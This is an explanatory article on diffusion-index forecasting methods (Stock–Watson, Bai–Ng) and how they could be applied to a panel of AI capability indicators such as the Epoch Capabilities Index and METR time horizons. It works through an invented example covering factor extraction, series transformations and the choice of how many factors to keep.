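# Diffusion-index forecasts of AI capability and whether factor-estimation error should widen their intervals

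## What a diffusion-index forecast is

A diffusion-index forecast is a statistical forecast that uses many related data series to predict a single target. The forecaster first compresses the series into a few common factors, which are unobserved quantities that move many of the series together, and then predicts the target from the estimated factors. Economists built the method to forecast variables such as industrial production and inflation. Forecasters could also apply it to frontier AI, the most capable systems available at a given date, where the series would be benchmark scores, computing power used in training, and investment.

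The factors can't be observed directly, so the forecaster has to estimate them, and the estimates are always somewhat off. A careful forecast also comes with an interval, a range meant to contain the answer with a stated probability, such as 95%. Whether the error in the factors should make that interval wider depends a good deal on what the interval is supposed to contain.

### Why use many series

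Someone who wants to predict next year's inflation has hundreds of candidate predictors and no obvious way to choose among them. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002), the economists James Stock and Mark Watson point out that the standard models of the time, in which the variables predict one another, typically had fewer than ten variables. The forecast therefore depended on which ones the modeller picked. For example, a modeller who wanted to use economic activity to predict inflation might have to choose between the unemployment rate, the share of factory capacity in use, and the gap in gross domestic product. Stock and Watson instead kept all the candidates and averaged out the variation peculiar to each.

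Suppose each of 40 series is the sum of a common part and its own noise, and the noise is unrelated across series. The noise in the average of the 40 is then about a sixth as large as the noise in one of them (the square root of 40 is 6.3), while the common part is unchanged. One badly measured series does little harm. In an ordinary regression, each extra predictor adds a coefficient to estimate, but here extra series make the estimate of the factor more precise, which is why Stock and Watson (2006), in the lecture *Forecasting and Now-Casting with Disparate Predictors*, call having many series a "blessing" of dimensionality.

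The benefit of using more series has limits. Boivin and Ng (2006) relay an earlier finding by Watson that adding series beyond about 50 improved forecasts less. Averaging also doesn't remove noise that the series share. If ten coding benchmarks have the same flaw, their average has it too.

Stock and Watson borrowed the term "diffusion indexes" from business-cycle analysts at the US National Bureau of Economic Research, who used it for measures of how far a set of economic variables moved together. Stock and Watson saw their estimated factors as serving the same purpose.

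### Stock and Watson's forecasts of the US economy

Stock and Watson used a panel (a table of many series observed over the same periods) of 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1998. The series fell into 14 categories, including output, employment, stock prices and exchange rates, and only 149 of them covered the whole period. Stock and Watson forecast four measures of real activity (industrial production, personal income, sales and employment) and four price indexes, each 6, 12 and 24 months ahead.

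To test the method, they ran a backtest starting in January 1970. They standardised the series, extracted the factors and fitted the regression using only observations up to that month, made the forecast, then moved forward one month and repeated the process until the end of the sample. The backtest was imperfect because it used the revised figures of 1999, not those a forecaster in 1970 would have seen. The main benchmark was an autoregression, which predicts a series only from its own past.

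Stock and Watson's factor forecast of industrial production 12 months ahead had a mean squared error 57% as large as the autoregression's. The improvement is smaller without squaring. The autoregression's typical error was 4.9 percentage points of annual growth, and the factor forecast's was about 3.7, or a quarter less. Employment forecasts improved much less, with a mean squared error ratio of 0.91. For consumer prices, factors alone did worse than the autoregression, with a ratio of 1.30 at 12 months. The factor forecasts beat the autoregression only when they also used past inflation, and with a single factor and past inflation the ratio was 0.64.

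The companion paper, *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* (2002), repeats the industrial production exercise with the 149 complete series and gets a ratio of 0.58. With one factor, the ratio was 0.94, only a slight improvement. Two factors gave 0.62, three gave 0.55, and a fourth brought no further improvement. This is probably relevant to anyone who plans to summarise AI progress in one index, though AI data may not resemble US economic data.

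Later results were more modest. In the 2006 lecture, Stock and Watson forecast nine US series from 131 predictors and compared several methods with a simple average of many small forecasts. Over the first half of the test period, the basic factor model had an average error ratio of 0.96, against 1.12 for the autoregression. Its lead narrowed over the second half, when the ratios were 1.00 and 1.07. Forecasters in many countries still use factor models to estimate the current state of the economy before the official figures arrive, as *Lessons from Nowcasting GDP across the World* (Cascaldi-Garcia, Luciani and Modugno, 2023) describes.

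### The two equations

The method rests on two equations. The first describes the panel:

$$x_{it} = \lambda_i' F_t + e_{it}$$

Here $x_{it}$ is the value of series $i$ in period $t$, with $N$ series and $T$ periods in total. $F_t$ is the list of factors in that period, usually short. $\lambda_i$ holds the loadings of series $i$, which measure how strongly it responds to each factor. The prime mark means that each factor is multiplied by its loading and the results are added. The idiosyncratic error, $e_{it}$, is the part of $x_{it}$ that the factors do not explain.

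The second equation describes the target:

$$y_{t+h} = \alpha' F_t + \beta' W_t + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

The equation forecasts the target $y$ at a horizon of $h$ periods. $W_t$ contains a few observed variables, such as a constant and recent values of the target. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights on the factors and the observed variables. The last term, $\varepsilon_{t+h}$, is the future shock, which today's information does not help to predict. Economists call this kind of equation a factor-augmented regression.

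Consider an invented panel of 40 AI-related series over 20 quarters. The series include the quarterly gain in the best score on a coding benchmark, growth in the largest known training run, and growth in data-centre spending, each standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose one factor, which can be thought of as the general pace of progress, drives them all. If the coding series has a loading of 0.8, then in a quarter when the factor is one unit above its average, the coding gain should be 0.8 units above its own average. If the gain is 1.1, the remaining 0.3 is idiosyncratic error, perhaps because one company released a model specially tuned for coding.

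Suppose the target is the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index over the next four quarters, so $h = 4$. The research group Epoch AI estimates this index, a single capability scale, from many benchmarks. $W_t$ contains a constant and the index's rise over the past four quarters.

1. Estimate the factor from the 40 series by principal components, a method that finds the weighted averages of the series that capture the most shared variation.
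2. Regress the target on the factor and on $W_t$, using the quarters whose outcomes are already known (at most 16 of the 20), and then put the latest values into the fitted equation.

Say the regression gives a coefficient of 4 on the factor, a constant of 5 and a coefficient of 0.5 on the past rise. If the factor now stands at 1.5 and the index rose by 12 points over the past year, the forecast is 4 × 1.5 + 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 17 points.

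The factor has no natural unit. If we double it and halve all the loadings and $\alpha$, both equations fit exactly as well as before and the forecast is the same. With several factors, we can also mix them in different proportions ("rotate" them) and adjust the coefficients so that the fit and forecast don't change. So factor-estimation error means the gap between the estimated factor and the true one after allowing for arbitrary scale and rotation.

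### Where the forecast can go wrong

Four things can put the actual rise somewhere other than 17 points.

- The future shock. A company holds back a release, or somebody finds a better training method. More data about the past will not remove this error.
- The regression coefficients. The 4, the 5 and the 0.5 come from at most 16 observations. More periods would pin them down better.
- The estimated factor. If the true value is 1.2 and not 1.5, the forecast is too high by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points. More series help here, provided that their noise is not shared.
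- A wrong model. The panel may have two factors where the forecaster assumed one, or the link between investment and capability may have changed last year. Neither more series nor more periods will reliably cure this, and the standard interval formulas leave it out, because they start by assuming that both equations are right.

Stock and Watson proved that as the numbers of series and periods both grow, the forecast from estimated factors converges on the forecast from the true factors. This is reassuring for very large panels but of little help with 40 series. They also assumed factors without lasting trends, which is an awkward condition for AI data. In the same paper, they listed measuring the estimated factors' uncertainty as an open problem. Jushan Bai and Serena Ng (2006) provided a measure in *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions*.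 Their theory lets forecasters ask whether the interval should include factor-estimation error along with the future shock and the coefficient error, and how much it matters compared with those two and with the risk of a wrong model.

### The average outcome and the actual outcome

A confidence interval gives a range for the conditional mean, which is the average outcome to expect given today's information. In the equation, the conditional mean is $\alpha' F_t + \beta' W_t$, with the true factors and coefficients and without the shock. A forecast interval gives a range for the outcome itself, $y_{t+h}$, which includes the shock, so it is wider, often much wider.

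Bai and Ng give a 95% interval for each. When the errors are independent, their variances add. In the invented example, the future shock might have a standard deviation of 4 points, the coefficient error 2 points and the factor error 1.2 points.

| 95% interval around a forecast of 17 points | Without factor error | With factor error | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the conditional mean | 13.1 to 20.9 | 12.4 to 21.6 | 17% |
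| For the outcome | 8.2 to 25.8 | 7.9 to 26.1 | 4% |

The same factor error matters a lot in the upper row but hardly at all in the lower one, where the future shock is much larger. Bai and Ng describe this pattern. In large samples, the shock accounts for most of the uncertainty about the outcome, though an interval built from the shock alone is still too narrow. The conditional mean doesn't include the shock, so one can ignore the factor error there only when the panel has very many series relative to its number of periods.

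The right interval depends on the question. Whether the index will rise by more than 20 points next year is a question about the outcome, while whether the underlying pace of progress has picked up is closer to a question about the conditional mean. The intervals for the outcome and the conditional mean are easy to confuse because both are centered on the same number.

### How people extrapolate AI progress now

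Most forecasts of AI capability don't use a panel. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, summarises the usual method as picking an indicator, estimating its rate of change and solving for the date when it crosses some threshold. A popular indicator is the time horizon of the evaluation organisation METR, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains as the human working time of tasks that a model completes with 50% probability. Other forecasts use a single index built from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the frontier grows by 0.55 units a year on such an index, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This interval is for the slope of the trend. Over three years it implies a rise of 1.35 to 2.01 units in the trend line, but an interval for the best model's position on the index would have to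 be wider. A panel might give some warning of a change in the trend. If investment and training compute slow down before benchmark scores do, a factor that includes those inputs may pick up the slowdown, which a trend line through the scores will miss.

Some AI forecasting work has elements of a diffusion-index forecast. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) adds one more series, training compute, to the time-horizon trend. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that forecasters track several leading indicators at once and bring in econometricians. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, had already listed compute, talent, investment and benchmark performance as candidate indicators.

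No published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure for AI, from a panel over time to estimated factors to a forecast with an interval. The closest is *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which predicted the first principal component of several benchmarks from release date, then predicted a target benchmark from that component. In a backtest, this method beat using release date alone. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that three factors predicted held-out benchmarks of economically useful work modestly better than one, although one factor did better with learning methods based on decision trees. Both studies use a table with one row per model, whereas a diffusion index needs one row per period, so applying the econometric theory to this evidence takes some judgement.

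The extra series might not improve the forecast. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tried to predict advances in 204 capabilities of electronic components, first from the history of the frontier alone and then with twenty more indicators of the products on sale and their makers. The additional indicators did not improve the forecasts. I don't consider this result decisive, because the study covered components rather than AI models and its indicators included nothing like training compute or investment. But it is a reason not to assume that more data will improve a forecast.

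The data are also sparse. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. A panel over time partly avoids this problem, because the best score in a quarter and the largest training run in that quarter can come from different models. But it still needs compute estimates, and the audit found none for any of its closed models released in 2026.

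## Building a panel of AI indicators

A forecaster should choose the target first, because it determines which series can go into the panel. Three obvious candidates for frontier AI are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, and the score on a single benchmark.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a target

In the ECI, a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation as

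$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how fast the score climbs around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so to get from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

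Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only the scores and not release dates or training compute. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B and another has scores on B and C, benchmark B connects them. The December 2025 version of the method, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 scores, so about four in five were missing.

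Like a factor, capability has no natural unit, and its zero point is also arbitrary. The December 2025 paper set the scale by fixing the difficulty of an easy benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so an ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. On the paper's scale, that distance was 0.68 or 0.84 units, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 24 to 29 ECI points.

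According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other things people care about may not change in proportion. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. The paper's formula for converting capability into a time horizon, $\exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58)$, gives nearly the same result, with one doubling for every 0.19 units of capability, or 4.5 to 5.5 index points.

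Past values of the ECI can also change, because Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly and new results can slightly shift the values of old models. The method has changed too. The December 2025 paper used least squares, while *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the current approach. A backtest that uses only the data available at the time would need copies of the index saved at each past date.

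### The METR time horizon as a target

The suite behind version 1.1 of METR's time horizon has 228 software tasks. Engineers attempt each task, typically about four times, and METR takes the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* notes that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI attempts the tasks, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

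METR's original method fits a curve to the results of each AI $j$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j - b_j \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the AI completes a task of length $t$. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero, which is $2^{a_j/b_j}$. For an invented AI with $a = 3.6$ and $b = 0.6$, and with $t$ in minutes, the 50% horizon is $2^6$, or 64 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 13 minutes. Both figures are task lengths, not the time for which the AI can work, because METR's calculation ignores how long the AI takes.

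Forecasters usually count progress on this measure in doublings, but the doublings aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* fitted a flexible curve to the same data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

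The latest horizons are also much noisier than the earlier ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite has few very long tasks, the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses, and the best models are close to the suite's ceiling.

Errors in the human times may matter less than one would expect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results. This widened the intervals for the horizons by 14% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variant. A panel would use the growth rate of the horizon, which is unaffected by an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor. An error that grows with task length would still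 affect it, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible source of such an error, which is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers.

METR's chart for version 1.1 ended in May 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives an update on the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. It reports time horizons and an index called MCI, which has its own modelling method. MCI could also serve as a target if METR computes it for enough older models to give it a history.

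According to the update's full title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks show part of the reason. METR added some that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Timing several engineers on a task that lasts weeks is expensive, and automatic scoring can't determine whether a research idea is good. In one new test, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. A test that every model fails can't show growth, so it adds nothing to a panel until some model passes.

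### A single benchmark as a target

A benchmark score is the easiest target to understand, but it soon nears its maximum. Epoch AI puts the recent pace of the frontier at 14 ECI points a year. At that pace, the best models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about a year, and on WeirdML in two and a half. If the best score is already 80%, a forecast for next year is mostly an estimate of how far below 100% scores will stay because of errors in the benchmark itself.

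A single benchmark may still be the right target for someone interested in one skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities. For general progress, the ECI is better because it can keep tracking progress after individual benchmarks saturate, and the worked example uses it as the target.

### Turning models into quarters

A diffusion index needs data organized by period, so the forecaster converts the table of models into a frontier series. This series lists the best value that any released model had reached by the end of each quarter.

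Epoch AI lists these successive leaders on the ECI: o1-mini at 136.6 (12 September 2024), o1 at 142.7 (17 December), Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (31 March 2025) and o3 at 147.1 (16 April). The frontier therefore rose by 6.0 points in the last quarter of 2024 and by 2.0 in the first quarter of 2025. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out one day later, with no change in the pace of research, the first-quarter rise would have been zero and those 2 points would have counted towards the second quarter.

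Release dates add another kind of noise because companies specialise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a multimodal one, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. In a quarter when only Anthropic releases a model, several coding series may rise together while the multimodal ones don't change. This shared movement is noise correlated across the coding series, not general progress.

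Frontier series also tend to select models that scored well by luck. If three models are equally capable and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 points on average. Averaging the top few models would reduce this bias and soften the jumps, but the series would then measure capability slightly behind the frontier.

The sample would also shrink, from the 179 models in the December 2025 data to about 20 rows if the panel covered five years. Monthly rows would raise that to 60, but in many months no model sets a record on a given benchmark, so most of the extra rows would contain zeros.

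Even the 20 quarters overstate how much information there is. Only 16 have a known four-quarter outcome, and if the index has no history from before the panel, the first few also lack a value for the past year's rise, which leaves 13. The outcomes also overlap. The March-to-March and June-to-June rises share three of their four quarters, so they would have a correlation of 0.75 even if the quarterly gains were independent. The 16 outcomes contain only four non-overlapping years, so an ordinary regression formula that assumes 16 independent errors will make the coefficients look much more certain than they are.

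### Transforming the series

A score can't pass 100%, so equal gains in percentage points don't represent equal progress. The usual remedy is the logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the score as a fraction. On this scale a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41 and a rise from 90% to 95% as 0.75. If the ECI equation is right, the logit has another advantage:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b C_m - \alpha_b D_b$$

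The right-hand side is linear in capability. Apart from the constant, it has the same form as a one-factor panel equation, with capability as the factor and the benchmark's slope as the loading. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the forecaster should first rescale the scores so that 25%, the expected score from guessing, counts as zero.

Logits become unreliable when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a test of 200 independent questions, the standard error is 0.14 logits for a score of 50% but 0.51 for a score of 98%. A perfect score has no finite logit. Epoch AI replaces scores above 0.999 with 0.999 before fitting its model. In a panel of logits, that choice would turn a perfect score into 6.9, while a limit of 0.99 would turn it into 4.6, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes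 a similar problem in the index itself.

A simpler rule is to treat a benchmark as missing whenever its best score is below 10% or above 90%. Epoch AI uses the same limits for a related purpose, giving a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores fall between them. But the benchmarks on which progress is fastest reach 90% first and leave the panel, so an average over the remaining benchmarks would make progress look slower than it was.

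Training compute and spending have no ceiling, so the forecaster takes their logarithms, and does the same for time horizons. The change in the logarithm is a growth rate, and a doubling adds 0.69 to the logarithm whatever the original amount. The forecaster then takes quarterly changes and standardises each series, which removes the units.

### Joining one version to the next

If a benchmark is informative for one to three years and the panel covers five, most benchmark series will have to combine several tests. Placing their scores end to end can create a false acceleration. With the slopes given above, a 10-point rise in ECI corresponds to a rise of 0.8 logits on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI, so a series that switched from WeirdML to ARC-AGI would appear to grow 2.6 times as fast after the switch.

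To join them properly, the forecaster needs models with scores on both tests, and fits a line through them:

$$g(\text{new score}) = a + b\,g(\text{old score}) + \text{error}$$

Here $g$ is the chosen transformation, such as the logit. If the link slope $b$ is 1, the versions differ only by a constant, which differencing removes. Otherwise, the forecaster has to divide the changes on the new version by $b$ before adding them to the old series.

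The problem is easy to miss, as METR's move from version 1.0 to 1.1 shows. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models and found that the new horizons generally lay within the old confidence intervals. However, when Costa fitted a line to the new and old horizons of seven systems on a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 8 on the old version would differ by a factor of about 12 on the new one. The growth rate can therefore change by a fifth even though no individual estimate looks wrong.

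The fit uses only seven systems, and leaving out one at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa calculates that a reliable test for a slope 10% away from 1 would need about 31 systems. The fit also treats the old horizons as exact, which usually makes the estimated slope too small, so the true slope may be higher.

Whether two tests appear to move in parallel can also depend on the transformation. For six systems tested on both MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 0.976 with logits and 1.312 with raw percentages, so the tests appear to move in parallel only on the logit scale. With so few systems, the logit estimate is uncertain (0.793 to 1.159) and doesn't establish that no adjustment is needed.

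### Missing values and late data

Costa's audit covers 62 AI systems and public evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa chose the systems partly for the records that the original analysis needed, and names four earlier releases that the sample omits. The percentages therefore describe only these 62 systems, rather than the whole industry.

| Number of systems with | Closed (27) | Open-weight (35) | All (62) |
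|---|---|---|---|
| An estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| A METR time horizon | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Both | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The gaps differ between closed and open-weight systems. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems have no compute estimate, and none of the open-weight systems has a METR horizon. As Costa argues, treating the missing compute values as random would mean making a statistical assumption about what companies choose to disclose.

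A frontier series, such as the compute used in the largest known training run, can rise only when somebody discloses or estimates a larger value. If the leading companies stop publishing the details, the series goes flat, and the panel will show a compute slowdown that never happened. The forecaster should mark those quarters as missing, not as zero growth. Inputs that outsiders can still observe, such as company spending and data-centre capacity, can provide some of the missing information.

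Benchmark series have the same weakness in a milder form. If nobody runs a benchmark on the newest models, its best recorded score stays the same. Before recording zero change for a quarter, the forecaster should check that someone tested a leading model on the benchmark that quarter.

Stock and Watson's method for incomplete series can fill the gaps. It starts with rough guesses for the missing values, estimates the factors, replaces the guesses with the values the factors predict, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The filled-in values add no information about the factors, and they look less noisy than real data because they contain no idiosyncratic error. The method also works best when the gaps are unrelated to the missing values, which is doubtful for undisclosed training runs.

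The most recent quarter always has the most gaps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may arrive some time after a release and that METR may skip some releases entirely. The ECI is also delayed, because a new model needs at least four usable scores. Companies report their spending weeks after a quarter ends. A backtest has to reproduce these delays. If its March 2025 forecast uses a score published that June, the method will look better than it was.

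### Keeping the target out of the panel

The ECI is estimated from benchmarks. If the panel includes the same benchmarks, their errors enter both sides of the forecast equation.

Suppose that one benchmark's questions leak, and a new model scores far too high on it. This raises the estimated factor for that quarter and also raises the model's ECI, say by 1 point. The next year's models are tested on new questions, so the error disappears, and the measured rise in the ECI over that year is 1 point too small. After a few episodes like this, the regression will show that a high factor tends to come before slow progress, though the pattern is only measurement error. If the leak keeps inflating later scores, the same error can instead create a spurious positive relationship between the factor and later progress.

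The remedy is to recompute the index from benchmarks that are not in the panel, but this leaves much less data for the target. If 24 of the 38 benchmarks in the December 2025 data went into the panel, 14 would remain for the target. The average model had 7.4 scores. If these were spread evenly across the benchmarks, it would keep only 2.7, fewer than the four that the index requires. Leading models usually have more scores than average, so enough of them might still meet the requirement, but the target would be less precise.

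The forecaster could also keep the full ECI as the target and build the panel only from compute, investment and benchmarks outside the index. If the target is METR's time horizon, the panel would have to exclude both the 50% and 80% horizons and any benchmark that reuses METR's tasks. These exclusions don't remove errors that come from the models themselves. For example, a model trained heavily on exam-style questions will score too high on benchmarks both inside and outside the panel.

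### Whether more series help

Even when an AI panel has many gaps, adding every available series may not improve its forecasts. Boivin and Ng tested whether more series help in *Are More Data Always Better for Factor Analysis?* (2006), using simulations and US economic data. In a backtest designed to imitate real-time forecasting, factors from as few as 40 selected series often forecast as well as, or better than, factors from all 147.

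Adding series to a panel can make forecasts worse in two ways. First, the idiosyncratic errors of the new series may be correlated with those of the existing ones. Second, a factor that helps forecast capability may explain much of the variation in a small panel but little in a larger one. If investment predicts capability, for example, an estimate that keeps only the strongest factor may omit it once most of the series are benchmarks.

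Adding series to a panel can make its average less accurate when their errors are correlated. For example, a panel might have 40 series in five blocks of eight, all responding equally to one factor. If each series has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a block and zero between blocks, the error in the simple average has a standard deviation of 0.34. Adding 20 more benchmarks to the coding block makes the panel 50% larger but raises that standard deviation to 0.39, because coding then makes up nearly half of the average and its errors are correlated.

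Boivin and Ng dropped series whose errors were strongly correlated with another's, or gave them less weight, and both methods improved the forecasts. The number 40 comes from one set of US data, so it isn't a general rule, but the advice to look for shared errors before adding series applies at least as strongly to AI.

The public record of AI progress depends on very few sources. Of the 71 substantive quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 (73.2%) come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme, which would match two horizons, at 50% and 80%, for each of 26 systems. The record includes 16 sources, but it is as concentrated as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally. A fault in METR's tasks would affect all 52 results, so they aren't 52 independent pieces of evidence. The selection of systems affects these shares, and a panel with many other benchmarks would be less concentrated.

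### The example panel

The invented panel introduced earlier has five blocks of eight series, observed over 20 quarters.

| Block | Examples of its eight series | Form before standardising |
|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmarks | Best scores on tests of bug fixing and program writing | Quarterly change in the logit |
| Mathematics and science benchmarks | Best scores on competition problems and graduate-level questions | Quarterly change in the logit |
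| General reasoning and multimodal benchmarks | Best scores on puzzles and on questions about images | Quarterly change in the logit |
| Compute | Largest known training run, data-centre capacity, chip sales | Quarterly change in the logarithm |
| Investment | Data-centre spending, funding for AI companies | Quarterly change in the logarithm |

The target is still the four-quarter rise in the ECI, but the index is computed from benchmarks outside the panel. Errors may be correlated within a block, because coding benchmarks share release dates and flaws, and investment series share swings in stock-market sentiment. The example assumes that all 800 values are present and that every join between versions is correct. A real panel would meet neither condition, so the example's intervals will be narrower than an AI forecaster could justify with real data.

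## Extracting the factors when every series is rising

A forecaster could average the 40 standardised series in each quarter and use the average as the factor. Principal components improves on this by estimating the weights from the data, so that a series that moves closely with the others gets more weight than one that moves mostly independently. But the method produces factors from any set of series, even unrelated ones, and it is most likely to mislead when every series is rising, as nearly all AI series are.

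### The calculation

Let $X$ be the panel written as a table with $T$ rows and $N$ columns, so 20 quarters by 40 series in the example.

1. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Compute $XX'/(TN)$, a 20-by-20 table with one entry for each pair of quarters. The entry is large and positive if the same series were above average in both quarters.
3. Find the eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the table merely multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Keep the $r$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and multiply each by $\sqrt{T}$. These are the estimated factors $\hat F$, with one value per quarter and a standard deviation of 1.
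4. Compute the loadings as $\hat\Lambda = X'\hat F/T$. Each loading is the correlation between a series and a factor.

The eigenvalues add up to 1, and each is the share of the panel's variance that its factor accounts for.

Two series over four quarters can illustrate the method. Suppose the standardised values are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for the first series and 0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and −0.45 for the second, which gives them a correlation of 0.6. The first factor is then 1, 1, −1, −1. Both series are high in the first two quarters and low in the last two, though neither matches the factor exactly. Each has a loading of 0.89, and the factor accounts for 80% of the variance. If the correlation were zero, the first factor would still account for 50%, so a large share isn't by itself evidence that the series have anything in common.

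In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022) describe the other usual method, which weights the series by the eigenvectors of the $N$-by-$N$ correlation matrix. Both methods give the same factors apart from scale, so a forecaster can use whichever matrix is smaller.

### Why rotation doesn't change the forecast

In symbols, rescaling or rotating the factors means multiplying them by an invertible matrix $H$, and adjusting the loadings and coefficients cancels this out:

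$$\lambda_i' F_t = (\lambda_i' H^{-1})(H F_t), \qquad \alpha' F_t = (\alpha' H^{-1})(H F_t)$$

Suppose two factors contribute $4F_1 + F_2$ to a forecast. If $F_1 = 1.5$ and $F_2 = -0.4$, their contribution is 5.6 points. Another forecaster's software might instead return the sum and the difference of the two factors, which are 1.1 and 1.9. She would then estimate coefficients of 2.5 and 1.5, and the contribution would still be 2.5 × 1.1 + 1.5 × 1.9 = 5.6 points.

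Principal components settles the matter by convention, with factors that have a standard deviation of 1, are uncorrelated, and are ordered by the variance they account for. The sign is still arbitrary, so the software may well return a factor that falls when AI progress speeds up. In a backtest, the sign can flip when the forecaster adds another quarter's data. The regression coefficient changes sign too, so the forecast doesn't jump, but a chart of the factor does. Zhu fixes the sign by making each factor correlate positively with the average score.

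A label such as "the investment factor" therefore describes one of many equally good rotations. The forecast is the same under every rotation only if the regression keeps all the factors and estimates their coefficients by ordinary least squares. The choice of rotation matters if the forecaster drops a factor or uses a method such as ridge regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero.

### How many factors to keep

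With 20 quarters and 40 series there are at most 19 factors, because subtracting each series' mean removes one of the 20 dimensions. Together they account for all the variance, including noise, so the forecaster has to keep only some of them.

The standard criteria come from Bai and Ng, who published them in 2002. Hamilton and colleagues use the version that Stock and Watson recommend. If $s_j$ is the share of variance that factor $j$ accounts for, the forecaster picks the $r$ that minimises

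$$\ln\Big(1 - \sum_{j=1}^{r} s_j\Big) + r\,\frac{N+T}{NT}\ln(\min\{N,T\})$$

The first term falls as added factors explain more of the panel, and the second is a penalty for each factor. For the example panel the penalty is 0.225 per factor, so an extra factor has to account for at least 20% of the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained.

In parallel analysis, the forecaster simulates many panels of pure noise with the same dimensions as the real panel, extracts their factors, and keeps a real factor only if its share of the variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the same-ranked factor's share in the noise. The first factor can be surprisingly large even in noise. With 40 unrelated series and 20 quarters, it accounts for about 14% of the variance on average, and the 95th percentile is about 15% for the first factor and 13% for the second.

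Suppose the first four factors of the example panel account for 50%, 11%, 8% and 6% of the variance. Bai and Ng's criterion is −0.468 with one factor, −0.492 with two, −0.497 with three and −0.488 with four, so it selects three by a small margin. Parallel analysis keeps only one, because the second factor's 11% is less than the 13% that noise can produce.

The two rules disagree because the criterion compares the second factor's 11% with the 50% that remains after the first factor, while parallel analysis compares it with noise whose total variance has not been reduced by a first factor. That makes parallel analysis the harder test when the first factor is large. Neither rule is clearly right in a panel this small. The older Kaiser rule, which keeps every factor that explains more variance than an average series, keeps far too many here. It would keep about 13 factors from pure noise in a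 panel of the same dimensions.

These rules don't use the target, so the number of factors they give is a starting point, and the final choice can wait until the forecasting test.

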